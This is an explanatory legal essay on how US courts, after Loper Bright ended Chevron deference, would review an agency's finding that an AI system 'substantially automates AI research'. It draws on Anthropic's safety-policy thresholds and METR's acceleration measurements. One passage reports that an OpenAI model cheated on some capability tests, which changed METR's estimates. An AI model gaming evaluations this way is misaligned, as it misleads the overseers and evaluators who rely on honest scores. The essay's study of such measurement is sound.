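# Law or fact: how courts would review a finding that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold after Loper Bright

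## Agencies, courts and the end of Chevron deference

In judicial review of agency action, a US federal court decides whether a federal agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it. AI regulation may come to depend on this process, because one way to regulate AI is to write a statute with a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which duties or powers begin. Suppose Congress attaches safety duties to any AI system that "substantially automates AI research", a phrase that no enacted federal statute appears to contain. An agency tests a system, concludes that it has crossed the threshold, and issues a designation, which is a formal decision that the system meets the statutory definition. The developer sues. The judge must first settle how much weight to give the agency's conclusion, and that choice may determine the outcome. A developer with a better reading of "substantially" than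 the agency's can win if the judge interprets the word herself, but will probably lose if she asks only whether the agency was reasonable.

The standard of review is the test a judge applies to an agency's decision. Federal courts take their default standards from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). They have had to read that Act differently since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended forty years of judges deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. Lawson (2025), in *Then What?*, defines deference, as American courts use the word, as giving some weight to another official's decision, and notes that the weight can range from slight to nearly binding. So it helps to know which decisions Congress told courts to respect, and how much.

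### Section 706 of the APA

A developer usually cannot sue over a test report. Under the APA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, courts review final agency action, and they review most preliminary steps only as part of that review. A developer would therefore have to wait for the designation before challenging how the agency ran its tests. During the suit, the court may postpone the designation's effective date if necessary to prevent irreparable injury.

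The first sentence of Section 706 requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law", to interpret constitutional and statutory provisions, and to determine what the terms of an agency action mean or whether they apply. The court does this only when a party raises the point, and only as far as its decision requires. A judge reviewing the designation would therefore answer only the questions of law that the developer and the agency disputed.

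Two commands follow. Under clause (1) the court must compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, which would matter if Congress had ordered the agency to rule on a system and the agency sat on the file. Clause (2) is the developer's. It lists six grounds on which the court must set aside an agency's action, findings or conclusions:

- (A) The agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously, abused its discretion, or otherwise broke the law. An agency that ignored half of its own test results would be in trouble here.
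- (B) The agency violated a constitutional right, power, privilege or immunity. A developer that never got a chance to answer the evidence might plead due process.
- (C) The agency went beyond its statutory authority, for instance by designating a whole company when Congress let it designate only systems.
- (D) The agency skipped a procedure that the law requires, such as a public comment period.
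- (E) Substantial evidence does not support the agency's conclusion. This ground applies only in formal proceedings, where the agency decides on the record of a hearing that a statute provides for.
- (F) The facts do not warrant the action, in the unusual case where the court holds its own trial of the facts.

In making these judgments, the court reviews the whole record, or the parts a party cites, and takes account of "prejudicial error", so a mislabelled benchmark score that could not have changed the outcome would not normally lead it to set aside a designation.

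Three standards of review do most of the work under this section, and they differ in what the judge is allowed to think about.

In de novo review, the court decides the question itself and owes the agency's answer no deference. If the question is whether "AI research" includes routine data cleaning, the judge adopts the reading she finds best, even if the agency's reading is reasonable.

Under substantial evidence review, a court upholds an agency's factual finding if a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate to support it. For example, an agency might find that an AI system completed 60 of 100 research tasks without human help. A judge who would have counted 50 would still uphold that finding if the logs could persuade a reasonable person of it.

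Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court checks whether the agency reasoned soundly from the record, not whether it agrees with the result. If the agency chose one set of test tasks over another and gave sensible reasons that fit its evidence, the court does not substitute its own choice. Substantial evidence review, under ground (E), is confined to formal proceedings, but the opening words of clause (2) cover "findings" generally, so a finding made without a formal hearing must still survive arbitrary-and-capricious review under ground (A).

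In this section, Congress set one standard for reviewing findings and another for reviewing discretionary choices. It also told courts to decide questions of law, but did not expressly say whether they should decide them from scratch or ask whether the agency's view was reasonable. For four decades, under *Chevron*, courts asked whether the agency's view was reasonable.

### Chevron's two steps

*Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as though it sat under a single bubble, so a plant could avoid the permit by offsetting new emissions in one place with cuts in another. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a "source" was the whole plant or each piece of equipment. It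 used a two-step method, which the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes. At step one, a court used the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation to decide whether Congress had addressed the precise issue. If Congress had, the court enforced that answer regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court went on to step two and had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

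Suppose Congress left "substantially" undefined in the example threshold, and the agency issued a rule under which a system qualifies once it does half of the work hours in a research project. The developer argues for nine tenths. Under Chevron's second step, a judge who thought the developer had the better reading would still have had to uphold the agency's rule, because half is a reasonable reading of a vague adverb.

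Courts justified *Chevron* deference by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, it would rather have the agency fill it, since the agency has the experts and answers to an elected President. The presumption generally applied only where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law, and the Justices withheld it on questions of great economic and political significance. Even so, Lawson counts more than 18,000 court opinions citing *Chevron*. The Supreme Court last deferred under it in 2016, but lower courts kept applying it until the Court overruled it in *Loper Bright*.

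### The fishing boats

Loper Bright, the case that ended Chevron deference, arose from a rule about herring boats. Federal fisheries law lets regulators require fishing vessels to carry observers, who collect data for conservation. Congress had required three groups to pay for their observers: foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programs, and vessels in the North Pacific fisheries. It had not said whether Atlantic herring vessels must pay too. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain herring vessels. If the government did not supply an observer, the owner had to hire one. The agency estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent.

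Family fishing businesses sued, arguing that the statute gave the agency no power to make them pay. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found the statute not "wholly unambiguous", went to *Chevron*'s second step and deferred to the agency. One judge dissented, reasoning that Congress had settled the matter by naming the groups that pay and leaving these boats out. A second appeals court upheld the same rule in a companion case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*.

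The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*, and did not decide whether the herring boats had to pay. On 28 June 2024 six Justices overruled *Chevron*, vacated both judgments and sent the cases back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that courts must independently judge whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, and may not defer to an agency's reading "simply because a statute is ambiguous".

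Roberts's argument starts from the wording of section 706, in which Congress told courts to decide *all* relevant questions of law, with no exception for hard ones. Congress prescribed deferential review for fact-finding and policymaking in the same section, but not for questions of law, and Roberts took the omission as deliberate. He added that Congress mentioned constitutional and statutory provisions in one phrase, and that nobody thinks judges must defer to an agency about the Constitution.

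Roberts then turned to history. On his account, courts since the early republic had given respectful attention to executive officials' readings of statutes, particularly readings adopted early and held consistently, but had not treated them as binding. The APA wrote that practice into law. Some decisions of the 1940s were more deferential, but Roberts confined them to cases in which an agency applied a statutory term to particular facts. Lawyers still dispute what that limit means.

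The majority also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that Congress means for agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. Roberts reasoned that ambiguity often comes from haste, oversight or the limits of language, so it is poor evidence of such an intent. Courts routinely look for the best reading of ambiguous statutes in cases that don't involve an agency, and he saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency is a party.

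The most important passage for AI law is probably Chief Justice Roberts's response to the government's argument that agencies know their technical fields and judges do not. He wrote that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions, with help from the parties and the agency. The agency's reading can earn Skidmore weight, which is respect in proportion to its power to persuade. If Roberts is right, an agency cannot claim the last word on what "automates AI research" means merely because the subject is machine learning.

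Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Section 706 prescribes neither de novo review of legal questions nor deference, and that a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable has still "decided" a question of law. On the text alone, she seems to have the better argument. The majority conceded in a footnote that the section does not expressly require de novo review, and it relied instead on the long practice of courts. The holding therefore depends heavily on a reading of history that the dissent also contests, since the leading cases just before 1946 were deferential. Lower courts must still follow the ruling.

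One of Kagan's examples is a law directing federal agencies to bring about "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park. Applying it means deciding how much aircraft noise is compatible with natural quiet, how much of the park must be quiet, and for how many hours a day. She thought that courts have no special skill at making this decision, which she saw as mostly a trade-off among goods. "Substantially automates AI research" similarly attaches a word of degree to a condition that can be measured in several ways. Near the end of her dissent, Kagan asked "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" and predicted that courts would now play a commanding role in the answer.

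### What the ruling left in place

*Loper Bright* concerns questions of law. It left in place deferential review of agency fact-finding and policymaking, and Roberts used both as premises of his argument. Congress can still delegate to an agency the authority to define a term, fill in details or exercise judgment. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress did so, the court determines the limits of that authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that courts still apply arbitrary-and-capricious review when an agency uses policy discretion that Congress delegated to it.

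Eleven months later, the Supreme Court stated both standards of review in one case. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the Justices ruled 8–0 on 29 May 2025 that an appeals court had been too hard on the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, over its environmental review of a proposed railway. The appeals court had wanted the Board to consider the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the line. According to Bloomberg Government, Justice Kavanaugh's opinion states that courts generally review an agency's interpretation of a statute de novo, and typically review its use of discretion granted by a statute under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Walters writes in *Janus-Faced Interpretation* that *Loper Bright* had not specified the de novo standard so clearly. On discretion, Holland & Knight (2025) quote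 the Court's warning that judges should not micromanage agency choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

An agency that decides how many test runs a model needs, or how far to trace its effects on a laboratory's work, could plausibly claim the same latitude if Congress left those choices to it, but it would get none on the meaning of "AI research". Because the two standards now differ so much, each side has a strong reason to fight over which one applies. The developer will say that its complaint is about the meaning of words, and the agency will say that it used its judgment on technical evidence. Lawson asks whether litigants and lower courts will start to relabel questions of law as questions of policy, where deference survives, but he makes no prediction. He notes that the case law has never drawn a sharp line between law and policy, and that the effect of *Loper Bright* could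 be minimal if lawyers can recast old *Chevron* disputes as policy disputes. The Congressional Research Service is also unsure how many more cases agencies will lose. It thinks that their success rate in the lower courts may drop, but that judges may also rely on *Skidmore* weight or find delegations more readily than before.

*Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, so it governs only federal courts reviewing federal agencies. This limit matters for AI because states legislate on it too. A state court reviewing a state agency's designation under a state AI statute would apply that state's own law of judicial review. The majority did not rest its decision on the Constitution, although Justice Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* violated the Constitution as well. Congress could therefore prescribe a different standard, for all agencies or for one AI law, unless the courts adopted Thomas's view.

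### Mixed questions

A mixed question is whether established facts satisfy a legal standard whose meaning is settled. In the running example, the judge has decided what "substantially automates" means and nobody disputes the test logs, but the parties disagree about whether this system's performance fits that meaning.

Mixed questions of law and fact are the hard case because section 706 has a rule for questions of law and rules for findings and discretion, but none labelled for the combination. Treating a mixed question as law gives the judge the whole decision, while treating it as fact or judgment gives most of it to the agency. Law and fact are also hard to separate in practice, as Justice Kagan argued in her Loper Bright dissent. The Endangered Species Act protects "distinct" population segments of a species, and a regulator works out what "distinct" means largely by deciding whether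 particular animals qualify, such as the western gray squirrels of Washington State. Similarly, if an agency designates a system that writes and runs experiments but leaves the choice of research topic to people, it tells every other developer something about what the threshold means. Such questions are not rare. Kagan cited Justice Alito's observation that mixed questions far outnumber purely legal ones in immigration cases.

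## What must be decided before a system "substantially automates AI research"

An agency would need more than a test score to apply the four-word example threshold. It would have to settle what each word covers, establish what the system did, and make several judgments in between, such as how to score a task on which the system cheated. AI developers face the same difficulties with the thresholds in their own safety policies. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In a document dated the previous day, it had judged that its newest released model fell short. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns the company's expected rate of progress and the other a single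 model. If Congress wrote "system" into a statute, someone would have to decide whether the threshold applied to a company's progress or to a single model.

### What the words could mean

"AI research" may or may not include engineering. Building a large model takes a great deal of work that a university would not call research, such as writing code, running hardware, cleaning data and testing the result. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* names engineering as one of two broad kinds of work that go into a frontier model. If the statutory phrase includes engineering, Claude may already have crossed the threshold, since it writes about four fifths of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the phrase covers only choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, that figure proves little. Data work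 and evaluation are hard to classify on either reading. Inventing a new test of model ability is plausibly research, but repeatedly running an existing test probably isn't.

"Automates" leaves open how much a person may still do. Most people would say that a washing machine automates laundry even though somebody has to load it. On that view, a system automates experiments if it writes and runs them, even if a researcher approves each result. The developer would answer that Congress meant work without human review. Much of the human work may now be reviewing. The Next Web reports that as Claude produces more code, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions.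 On that evidence, a judge who read "automates" to require autonomy would probably side with the developer.

The verb "automates" is also in the present tense, so it may not cover a system that does excellent research in the agency's test laboratory but that its developer uses only to answer customer emails. Congress could avoid the problem by writing "is capable of automating", which would make the test result enough.

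Deciding whether a system "substantially" automates AI research requires first choosing a unit of measurement. Suppose a project has 90 small tasks that take a person one hour each and 10 large tasks that take 45 hours each, for a total of 540 hours. A system that does every small task has done 90 percent of the tasks but only a sixth of the labour. If people must still work through the large tasks one after another, the project finishes at most 1.2 times as fast. A developer could reasonably dispute whichever of these numbers an agency honestly reported.

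METR's Thomas Kwa, writing in a personal capacity about Anthropic's code output, reasons that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, no speedup in coding can raise even the total output of code past a fixed limit. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions. Their disagreement matters here because any estimate of "substantially" that infers research progress from code output needs a model of this kind.

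The word "system" also needs a definition. A model is a large file of learned numbers, and it usually carries out research with software tools, a budget of computing power, and perhaps hundreds of copies working in parallel. The same model might cross the threshold with these resources but not without them, so the agency has to know whether Congress was regulating the model, the product the developer sells, or the strongest arrangement anyone could build around the model. A developer that sells only the bare model will want the narrowest reading.

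Drafters can avoid much of this by using training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and others can check it afterwards. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A definition based on capability is closer to the risk, but the example threshold uses general terms throughout. The paper distinguishes definitions of this kind, which leave the evaluation to later interpreters, from those that set specific, objective criteria.

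### Facts and the judgments built on them

Even after a court has chosen a meaning for every word, the agency must prove some plain facts: which tasks the system attempted, what tools and how much computing power it had, how many tries it got, whether a person stepped in, and whether it had seen the problems during training. The agency can prove these facts with logs and witnesses, at least in principle.

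An evaluator cannot learn from a log how to score a run. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated this figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had cheated on some of the tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting a cheated run as a success raises the estimate, and counting it as a failure lowers it.

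Counting cheating as failure is the obvious choice if the agency wants to know how much useful research the system can do, since a laboratory has no use for a faked result. An agency that cares about what the system could do with better supervision might prefer to discard those runs, because they reveal little about whether the system could have solved the task without cheating. The choice depends on what the agency thinks the threshold is for, and the statutory words don't specify its purpose.

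Extrapolation is another such judgment. Anthropic's June essay quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. The two larger estimates for Sol therefore probably depend on extending a curve well past the tasks that METR had. An agency would also have to extrapolate from test problems to real research. Test designers prefer problems with clear answers because a computer can mark them, but much of research is deciding what to try next, and there is no answer key for those decisions.

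Finally, somebody must decide when a system's combined abilities are enough to count as substantial automation. A system might write excellent code and run most experiments unaided but choose poor research topics. The agency could average these results, require a pass in each, or give the most weight to whichever skill is scarcest. People who agree on every score can still disagree about how to combine them.

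### How developers define the threshold

Successive versions of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain three different definitions of automated research. Version 2.1, of March 2025, set two levels, according to Anthropic's policy page. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling", roughly the combined effect of more computing power and better methods. Anthropic has since replaced both.

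The entry-level test was hard to apply even before it disappeared. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Evaluators had to imagine a junior employee's whole job and decide whether the model could do all of it.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced a test of whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it meant capabilities. Anthropic had drafted the definition for its own use, with its own experts, and still had to clarify it within six weeks. An agency could hardly expect to do better with "substantially".

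The latest version on the policy page, 3.3, took effect on 26 May 2026. As Zinner describes the current policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is full replacement, meaning a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve, and it has several conditions:

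- Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate.
- Two baselines apply: the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research, and the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help.
- Automated research or engineering must plausibly explain a substantial share of the speedup, so a doubling that came only from hiring or extra computing power would not count.
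- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

The entry-level test and the replacement test both concern labour, at opposite levels of seniority, while the doubling test concerns results and could be met while people still do much of the work. The two current routes differ widely in practice. On 30 November, nearly three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The developer in the running example would quote that remark in its brief.

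Amazon also tests for automated research, but with a different emphasis. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) list it as one of three risk domains in the company's framework and connect it to severe risks such as weapons and offensive cyber operations. They assessed whether the model could independently generate research strategies that might speed up its own development, and concluded that it stayed within Amazon's thresholds. They also write that Amazon uses evaluation results to define each threshold. That may be sensible for a company, but it would muddle judicial review, because the meaning of the standard would depend partly on the evidence that somebody has met it.

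An agency would not find a ready-made definition elsewhere in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores reflect the reviewers' own criteria, and a young field was likely to score poorly against standards from industries like aviation. Even so, an agency that copied these definitions would keep most of the vagueness it was trying to remove.

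### The 2026 measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic counted work that Claude led under human supervision, and used its own models to make the ratings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a critic who listed the figure among his grievances against the company. Because the figure is a share of work, nobody can tell from it whether research as a whole got faster.

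To decide whether a system substantially automates AI research, Anthropic estimates how fast its models improve. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

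METR published the fullest outside measurement on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and compared how fast the scores of the company's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

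That interval understates the uncertainty because it takes the method of analysis as given. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 once METR adds models from other developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first would weaken the case that research sped up, while the second would have little effect on it.

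METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup but could not explain why it lasted. The 80 percent figure is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of what it saw. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap.

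Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them little thought and partly because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and question design of a staff survey and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

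The closest call concerned the models of July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR saw an unredacted version and calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic were inclined to think they had not.

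According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was still telling investors in early November that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold. On 10 November it removed that statement and announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had called its finding that the model did not meet the threshold "uncertain".

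### Disagreements that agreed numbers leave open

Even if the developer and the agency in the running example stipulated to all of these figures, they could still dispute the meaning of every word in the threshold.

| Statutory word | Agreed evidence | Reading that favours designation | Reading that favours the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI research" | Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code | Engineering is part of research | Research means choosing questions and designing experiments |
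| "automates" | Claude "led" 26% of the work under human supervision | Leading the work is enough | People must no longer supervise it |
| "substantially" | Models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before | A large gain in pace is enough | The system must do most of the labour |
| "system" | The pace rose across a series of models, some of them unreleased | The laboratory's models and tools count together | Each model must qualify alone |

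The last row may be the most awkward for an agency because a rate of progress is a property of a laboratory over time rather than of any single model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its acceleration threshold. Days later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. An agency that could designate only a "system" would have to show how much of the acceleration came from the system before the court.

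Causation is a problem even if the agency may look at the whole laboratory. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That increase is too small if Congress requires AI itself to double the pace, but it may be enough under a rule like Anthropic's, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling. The choice of baseline also matters. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a later return to normal look like acceleration.

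The parties would also disagree about timing. The developer could say that "automates" describes what a system does now, so a designation that rests on a forecast, as Anthropic's own determination did, goes beyond the statute. The agency would reply that by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the laboratory has already done the research that produced it and may have used the resulting models to develop their successors.

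## The meaning of the words: what the court decides for itself

A developer that wants a judge to settle these disputes will present as many of them as it can as disputes about what Congress wrote. Its lawyers might argue as follows that a designation is mainly an exercise in statutory interpretation:

1. By defining the systems it wants regulated, Congress limits the agency's power. The agency may impose duties on a system that "substantially automates AI research" and on no other.
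2. Whether an agency has stayed within the limits of its power is a question of law.
3. Courts answer questions of law for themselves.

The first premise is hard to contest, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. If a system falls outside the definition, the agency cannot designate it, however dangerous it is. The second premise has support in *Loper Bright*, where the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority. The majority added that courts perhaps have the least reason to defer when the ambiguity is about the agency's own power. The third premise is the holding of the same case.

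But the second premise covers both where the limit lies, which depends on the meaning of words, and whether a particular system is past it, which also depends on what the system did. An agency can get the latter wrong without misreading anything. Suppose the judge and the agency agree that a system must complete 60 of 100 tasks unaided, but the agency miscounts the logs and so exceeds its authority. If that made the count a question of law, judges would have to recount the logs themselves, and the deferential standards that Congress wrote for findings would apply to almost nothing. The Supreme Court came close to this position in *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), when it had courts decide afresh certain facts on which an agency's jurisdiction depended, but later courts have rarely followed it. So the argument probably supports letting the judge decide what the definition means, but not the whole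 designation.

### Finding the best reading

*Loper Bright* requires a judge to find a statute's "single, best meaning", which is fixed at enactment. If Congress passed the example threshold in 2027, the judge would ask what its words meant in 2027, even if laboratories used them differently by the time of the lawsuit. The statute could still cover systems that nobody had imagined when it passed, if they fit the 2027 meaning.

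She would start with the text. In ordinary usage, to automate a process is to make it run with little or no human effort, and "little or no" is what the parties dispute. Courts try to read a statute so that every word adds meaning. If "automates" already meant doing all of the research without people, "substantially" would have to soften it or else add nothing. The agency would argue that Congress added "substantially" because it expected people to stay involved. This is probably the agency's best textual argument, and it seems to defeat a developer's claim that any human supervision is enough to keep a system below the threshold.

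The argument does not establish how much automation is enough. Courts have read "substantially" in more than one way. In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that lets people who beat the federal government in court recover their legal fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified". Justice Scalia noted that the word can mean "to a high degree" or "in the main", and chose the second. In *Toyota v. Williams* (2002), which concerned a disability that "substantially limits" a person's activities, the Court took the word to mean considerably or to a large degree, and set a demanding test that Congress rejected as too strict six years later. A developer would cite *Pierce* and argue that a system must do most of the research. The agency would answer that a quarter of the research is a considerable amount. Neither case would bind a judge interpreting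 a new statute, but she could consider both readings.

Structure means the rest of the statute. If Congress wrote "fully automates" in another section, "substantially automates" must require less. If it set a numerical threshold elsewhere, the judge may infer that it deliberately chose a word of degree here. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an AI rule with this structure, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. One definition in the order covered models that could pose a serious risk, for instance by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make weapons. A second definition, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The drafters evidently did not think of "substantially" as a substitute for a number.

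A statute's purpose can help a judge choose between readings that the words allow. If the statute opens with a finding that AI progress may become too fast for anyone to oversee, she has a reason to measure "substantially" by the pace of research. If Congress wrote that it feared losing human control over research, she has more reason to measure it by the share of work that people still supervise. But legislators often have several purposes, and they usually also want to avoid burdening companies that fall outside the definition.

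Finally, a judge may consider technical usage when Congress borrows a term from a specialised field. The best evidence would be that AI researchers used "automates AI research" in a settled way when Congress enacted the statute. The developers' safety policies do not show a settled usage. Anthropic alone has defined its threshold for automated research in three ways, which suggests that the field has not yet agreed on a definition. The shorter term "AI research" may have a steadier usage, which the parties could show from job descriptions, budgets and conference programmes.

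### Machine guns

The closest precedent for the verb in the example threshold is *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a gun case that the Supreme Court decided partly on the meaning of "automatically". Since 1934 Congress has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. A semiautomatic rifle fires once for each engagement of the trigger. A bump stock is a plastic casing that lets such a rifle slide back and forth. Each shot's recoil pushes the rifle back, away from the shooter's stationary finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand keeps pushing the front of the rifle forward, so the trigger bumps into the finger and the rifle fires again. With practice, a person can fire at a rate approaching that of some machine guns.

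The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It reversed its position after a gunman used such rifles to kill 58 people at a Las Vegas music festival in 2017. Its 2018 rule defined "automatically" to mean functioning through a "self-acting or self-regulating mechanism" that fires several rounds with a single function of the trigger. The ATF told owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks or face prosecution. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued to challenge the rule.

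The Court held, six to three, that ATF had exceeded its authority. Justice Thomas reasoned that the trigger functions again each time it resets, so each shot needs its own function of the trigger. Even if one function were enough, he wrote, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing forward with the other hand. ATF replied that the user of an ordinary machine gun also has to keep holding the trigger down. Thomas answered that holding the trigger is part of its function, but pushing the front grip is additional manual input. ATF also weakened its case by conceding that a rifle without a bump stock is not a machine gun even when a skilled shooter bump-fires it, and that the Ithaca Model 37 shotgun does not fire multiple shots automatically.

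Neither side disputed any step of the rifle's firing cycle, so the Court could treat the whole case as a question about the meaning of the definition and did not need to ask whether substantial evidence supported any of ATF's findings. The case was still technical, and the Independent Institute, a think tank, notes that Thomas included diagrams and an animated graphic of a rifle's moving parts.

A developer would compare a researcher who approves each experiment to the shooter's forward hand, and argue that the system does not "automate" anything because it stops without that continuing human input. The comparison is attractive but incomplete, because Congress tied "automatically" to a single function of the trigger. Thomas relied on that link when he rejected the argument that one automatic aspect of the weapon's operation was enough. The example threshold specifies no single human action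 after which everything else must happen unaided, and the word "substantially" suggests that partial automation counts. A court could apply Thomas's method to an AI case more easily than it could reach his result.

*Cargill* also shows that a court may give a statute's purpose little weight. ATF argued that Congress restricted machine guns because they eliminate the manual movements a shooter would otherwise make, and that excluding bump stocks would let people evade the law. Thomas replied that his reading came nowhere close to making the statute useless. An agency could expect the same answer if it argued that a narrow reading of "automates" would exclude dangerous systems.

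ATF also faced a problem because breaking the rule could lead to prosecution. In the lower court, a majority of the judges found the definition at least ambiguous and applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the person who might go to prison. If Congress made it a crime to run an undeclared system past the example threshold, a developer would invoke the same rule, and a court might decide a close question about "substantially" in the developer's favour because the law is criminal.

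### Gun kits

The government won a later firearms case, *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, in March 2025. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. A 2022 ATF rule applied this definition to kits of parts from which buyers assemble guns at home. The Justices voted seven to two to uphold the rule against a challenge to it as a whole.

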